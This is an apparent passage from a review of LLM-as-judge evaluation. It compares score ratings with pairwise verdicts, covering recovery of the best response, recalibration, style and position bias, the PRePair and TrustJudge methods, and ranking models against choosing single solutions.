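A response with score S has an expected quality of ρS. The judge picks the response with the highest score, so the expected quality of its choice is ρ times the expected highest score. S and O have the same distribution, so this is also ρ times the expected quality of the best response. A random choice has an expected quality of zero, so recovery equals ρ. The formula predicts 27% recovery in the main experiment, where measured recovery was 21.0%. It also works fairly well for five other judges on a shared set of 500 prompts, even though their ratings often tied.

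| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The choice of candidates can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad responses to the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating similar responses. In a pilot closer to best-of-N selection, one model wrote all four responses to each of 24 prompts. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%.

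On the MATH problems, differences between problems accounted for only 30% of the variance in correctness. The overall correlation was 0.38, and the correlation within problems was 0.30, which is close to the judge's recovery. Landesberg tested only ratings on these problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether pairwise comparisons would select correct solutions more often.

### Why recalibration does not repair a ranking

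Landesberg proves that applying any strictly increasing function to the ratings leaves the highest-rated solution in first place and tied solutions tied. For example, suppose solutions rated 10 are correct 75% of the time and those rated 8 are correct 60% of the time. If an incorrect solution is rated 10 and a correct one is rated 8, replacing the ratings with these probabilities still ranks the incorrect solution first.

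Averaged over the five judges, order-preserving recalibration raised the overall correlation by about 23% but lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points. Adding response length to the calculation raised recovery by 2.6 points, because length can break ties and reorder responses. But it also lowered agreement on decided pairs by 3.7 points, so length was not a reliable guide to quality.

The proof assumes one score per solution. If a program averages several ratings, converting each one to a probability first can change the order of the solutions. Suppose a 4 means a 10% chance of being correct, a 7 means 30%, an 8 means 50% and a 10 means 90%. A solution rated 10 and 4 averages 7, below the 7.5 average of one rated 7 and 8. After conversion, the first solution averages 50% and the second 40%. Whether the new order is better depends on how well the converted values describe single ratings.

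### When style decides the comparison

A judge that sees two answers together may prefer one because of a difference that should not matter. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested three such differences: an assertive tone, wordiness and flattery. The judges were four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge either compared two answers in both orders, with ties allowed, or rated each answer from 1 to 7.

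In the first experiment, the researchers recorded which of two chat answers from MT-Bench a judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer in one of the three styles without changing its facts. The judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of pairs when comparing the answers and about 9% when rating them. The three styles had almost the same effect.

Tone can be a legitimate reason to prefer a chat answer, so the second experiment used a stricter criterion. The researchers wrote 400 prompts with three formatting instructions each, such as how many paragraphs to write, and used a program to check whether answers followed them. When two answers followed every instruction and differed only in style, the judges gave them equal ratings in 85% to 93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

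They also tested the two larger judges on answers that broke one, two or three of the instructions. When the answers kept their original style, the judges were good at identifying the better one in both formats, particularly when the other broke several instructions. When the worse answer broke one or two instructions, making it more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of pairwise verdicts. Accuracy with ratings hardly changed. Insensitivity to small differences therefore can't be the only reason the change of style had little effect on ratings.

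Tripathi and colleagues recommend ratings for instruction following and correctness. Their results support ratings better for instruction following than for correctness, because the experiments did not test factual or mathematical correctness. They also did not study judges that reason before answering, leaving them to later research. A judge that has worked out a calculation may be harder to sway with a confident tone.

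*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that whether ratings or pairwise verdicts work better depends on the pairs being judged. The study used 1,131 human judgments from MT-Bench and 319 pairs from the adversarial part of LLMBar. In each LLMBar pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks attractive but departs from it. The table shows agreement with human preferences.

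| Judge | LLMBar: ratings | LLMBar: pairwise | MT-Bench: ratings | MT-Bench: pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

On LLMBar, GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts were less accurate than chance, so the attractive answers were misleading it. The disadvantage of pairwise judging shrinks as the judges get better, from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 points (six pairs) for GPT-4o.

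The researchers read the explanations for 100 incorrect verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge accurately described the weakness of the answer it chose but gave that weakness too little weight. In another case, the instruction asked for one example of artificial intelligence. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred an answer that listed many applications over one that described a robotic vacuum cleaner, because the list was broader.

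### Analysing each answer before comparing them

Jeong and colleagues' remedy, PRePair, has the judge analyse each answer in a separate call and then compare the answers with both analyses available. In the vacuum cleaner example, the judge noted in its separate analysis of the list that the instruction asked for only one illustration, and it then chose the other answer.

On the adversarial pairs, PRePair raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o-mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 85.9% to 86.2%. To check whether the separate calls mattered, the researchers also had judges write the same kind of individual analyses with both answers in view. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 37.6% this way, so nearly all of its improvement depended on not seeing the other answer during the analysis. GPT-4o did equally well either way.

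On MT-Bench, PRePair was about as accurate as ordinary pairwise judging for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and 2 to 3 points less accurate for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. It was still more accurate than ratings for all four models. A program can reuse an answer's analysis in every comparison involving that answer, so a tournament among 16 solutions would need only 16 extra calls.

PRePair may help less when a mathematical answer misses a case. In the HMMT problem that asks for the smallest value of xyz, the judge overlooked the second solution when it rated an answer of 576 in isolation. A separate analysis would probably repeat that mistake and approve the answer, and the judge would then have to overrule the analysis during the comparison. Jeong and colleagues did not test this kind of problem.

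### When one judge contradicts itself

In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues measured how often a judge's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, conflict with its pairwise verdicts. They also looked for contradictions among the verdicts. A set of answers counts as inconsistent if it contains either of these patterns:

- A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C.
- A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie.

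| Judge | Ratings conflict with verdicts | Inconsistent sets of four | Inconsistent sets of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 32.4% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 7.2% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 11.7% | 24.3% |

The figures are higher for sets of five mainly because a set of five answers contains ten groups of three, while a set of four contains only four. For GPT-4o, an inconsistency in about 3% of groups of three would produce roughly the rates in the table.

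Most of the inconsistencies involve ties. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if the verdicts differed, so position bias creates some of these ties. A tie can also mean that the judge can't detect a small difference. It may then tie A with B and B with C but still detect the larger difference between A and C, which is not irrational.

*TrustJudge* reduces the contradictions by using token probabilities. For ratings, it calculates a weighted mean on a finer scale. For verdicts, it adds the probabilities of each outcome over both orders and picks the most probable. With Llama 3.1 70B, conflicts between ratings and verdicts fell from 23.3% to 14.9%, and inconsistent sets of five fell from 15.2% to 4.4%. Accuracy improved much less, with the share of verdicts that matched the reference rising from 80.4% to 81.6%.

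The first pattern includes circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Several researchers have measured these cycles on general questions:

- Tripathi and colleagues found intransitive preferences in 10.8% of samples with Llama 3 8B and 7.6% with Llama 3 70B.
- *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

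The rates are not directly comparable because the answers differ. According to *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), cycles are known to be common when the alternatives are nearly equal. Feng and colleagues measure how serious the contradictions are by the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. A single cycle among three answers needs only one change.

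Cycles do less harm when the task is to choose a correct solution. If three solutions are all correct or all incorrect, deciding each pair by coin toss produces a cycle in two of the eight possible outcomes, but every choice is equally good. If one or two are correct, a cycle can occur only when the judge prefers an incorrect solution to a correct one. In a three-way cycle, a knockout picks the solution that sat out the first match, whereas win rates leave all three tied.

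There is another apparent contradiction in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, which reports clear pairwise verdicts between two sets of answers rated 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average. Ratings that high left little room on the scale to express a difference. The paper attributes the clear verdicts to forced choice, although its prompt allowed ties.

The two results need not contradict each other. With 50 ratings per answer and a standard deviation of about 0.6, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.12 points. GPT-4.1-mini's average gap of 0.36 points is three times as large, so it could reflect a small but real preference. The paper's significance test checked whether one model's answers received higher ratings across the 29 tasks, not whether the two answers to a particular task differed.

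### Ranking models is easier than choosing a solution

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, used pairwise verdicts to rank between 10 and 27 models on each of five benchmarks with known answers, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning. They removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the models had to write their own answers. The judge saw two models' answers, but not the correct answer, and said which it was more confident in. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry strength to each model and compared the resulting ranking with the models' accuracy.

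With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the two rankings ordered only 6% to 9% of model pairs differently on four benchmarks. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, they ordered 20% of pairs differently. The judge itself answered only 4.9% of these questions correctly. When the same judge graded each answer alone as correct or incorrect, the disagreement rose to 38.2% of pairs.

The next table shows the share of model pairs that each of the five judges ranks in the wrong order, calculated from that judge's average rank correlation across the benchmarks. Random ranking would get about 50% wrong.

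| Judge | Pairwise verdicts | Separate grades |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.5% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| o3 | 9% | 7.5% |
| Phi-4 | 20% | 48.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 19.5% |

Pairwise verdicts had a large advantage only for Phi-4, and part of it came from SimpleQA answers such as "I don't know". The accuracy ranking and the pairwise test both excluded these answers, but Phi-4 marked most of them incorrect when grading answers separately, which lowered the scores of cautious models. The separate grades had only two levels for attempted answers, so the experiment does not compare verdicts with 1–10 ratings. It also used about two to five times as many comparisons as separate grades.

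A judge can rank models well even if it often chooses the wrong solution, because errors partly cancel over many questions. Suppose model A answers 70% of questions correctly and model B 60%, and their successes are independent. Only A is correct on 28% of questions and only B on 18%. If the judge is right on 75% of these mixed pairs and tosses a coin on the rest, A wins

0.28 × 0.75 + 0.18 × 0.25 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 52.5%

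of comparisons. Over 1,000 questions, A then has about a 94% chance of winning the majority. A user with a single mixed pair still has only a 75% chance of receiving the correct solution, and verdicts on other questions can't improve it.

Gemma 3 27B is an extreme example. When it graded SimpleQA answers separately, it marked 91.3% of attempted answers correct, although even the best models were right on only about half. These grades would be nearly useless for choosing one answer. But Gemma marked 7.6% to 21.6% of the three weakest models' answers incorrect, compared with 1.2% to 2.2% for the three strongest. That difference was enough to rank the models better than its pairwise verdicts did.

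Differences in presentation can also help rank models. In about 58% of Remeli and Hardt's comparisons, both answers were correct or both were incorrect. GPT-OSS-20B's verdicts on these comparisons alone still put only 16% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 10% using every comparison. One reason is that less accurate models were more likely to keep writing after their final answer and repeat parts of the text, so penalising repetition also penalised weaker models. When one model writes all the candidate solutions, as in best-of-N selection, such differences between models can't help.

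To test whether repetition caused the preference, the researchers added repetition to answers and had o3 compare the pairs again. When both answers were correct or both were incorrect, the first answer won 65% of the time before the change. Its win rate fell to 29% when the repetition was added to it and rose to 81% when the repetition was added to the second answer. On 108 pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, they found no clear effect. This suggests that style has little influence on a capable judge's verdict when the judge can identify the correct answer, although the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

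### Testing the explanations

Pairwise judging can look better than rating because it removes ties, even if seeing the answers together adds nothing. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared ratings and pairwise verdicts on the same pairs of responses and found no significant overall difference. Many judges gave every response the same rating, so their ratings could not rank the responses. When ratings varied, they sometimes did better than verdicts. For Qwen 2.5 72B, agreement with the reference labels on coherence was 0.353 with ratings and 0.245 with verdicts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

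Ties don't fully explain why pairwise judging is more accurate. Jeong and colleagues compared pairwise verdicts with probability-weighted ratings, which rarely tie, on 358 chat pairs from RewardBench. Pairwise verdicts were still more accurate, by 12.3 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 7.3 for GPT-4, 4.2 for GPT-4o-mini and 3.6 for GPT-4o. Either seeing both answers or having to choose between them must have helped. The SCORPIO experiments provide clearer evidence that seeing solutions together helps in judging correctness, because they kept the rating scale the same.

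Weak judges can lose more accuracy from pairwise judging because of position bias. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026), judges had to tell successful conversations from unsuccessful ones. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was 94.3% accurate when the researchers compared its separate ratings, but only 55.0% accurate when it compared the conversations directly, because it tended to pick the first one. The larger Qwen3.5-27B reached 90.3% with ratings and 91.0% with direct comparisons. A weak judge can still rank models well, partly because random ordering spreads its position bias over many comparisons.

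Close pairs are hard to judge in either format. On ordinary pairs in the same study, the judges were less than 70% accurate, while choosing by conversation length alone was 61.3% accurate. Judging correctness differs from judging quality because two nearly identical solutions can have different answers. Comparing them can make it easy to find the step where they diverge, as in the problem about arranging numbers around a circle.

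Evidence on code mostly favours pairwise judging. Jiang and colleagues tested correctness directly and found that isolated ratings did significantly worse than pairwise verdicts on generated programs. They attribute this to the lack of a direct comparison, but their pairwise judges could not answer "tie", so tied ratings may also have contributed. *CriterAlign* (2026) predicted which of two coding responses people preferred with 61.8% accuracy by judging both together on each criterion. The best method that scored them separately reached 55.0%. People's preferences also depend on things like appearance and brevity, so this is only indirect evidence about correctness.

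Neither format can make up for a judge that doesn't understand the code. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), the best pairwise methods were about 65% accurate on translated code and struggled to reach 50% on generated code. The most accurate methods gave the same verdict in both answer orders less than 25% of the time. Methods that rated single answers better also tended to compare answers better, so the choice of judge seems to have mattered in both formats.

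Ratings won Landesberg's best-of-four test despite using less computation. The six pairwise comparisons used 2.4 times as many tokens as the four ratings for GPT-4.1-mini and 2.1 times as many for GPT-5. A fairer test would have spent the extra tokens on a second rating for each response, which might have widened the ratings' lead by breaking some ties.
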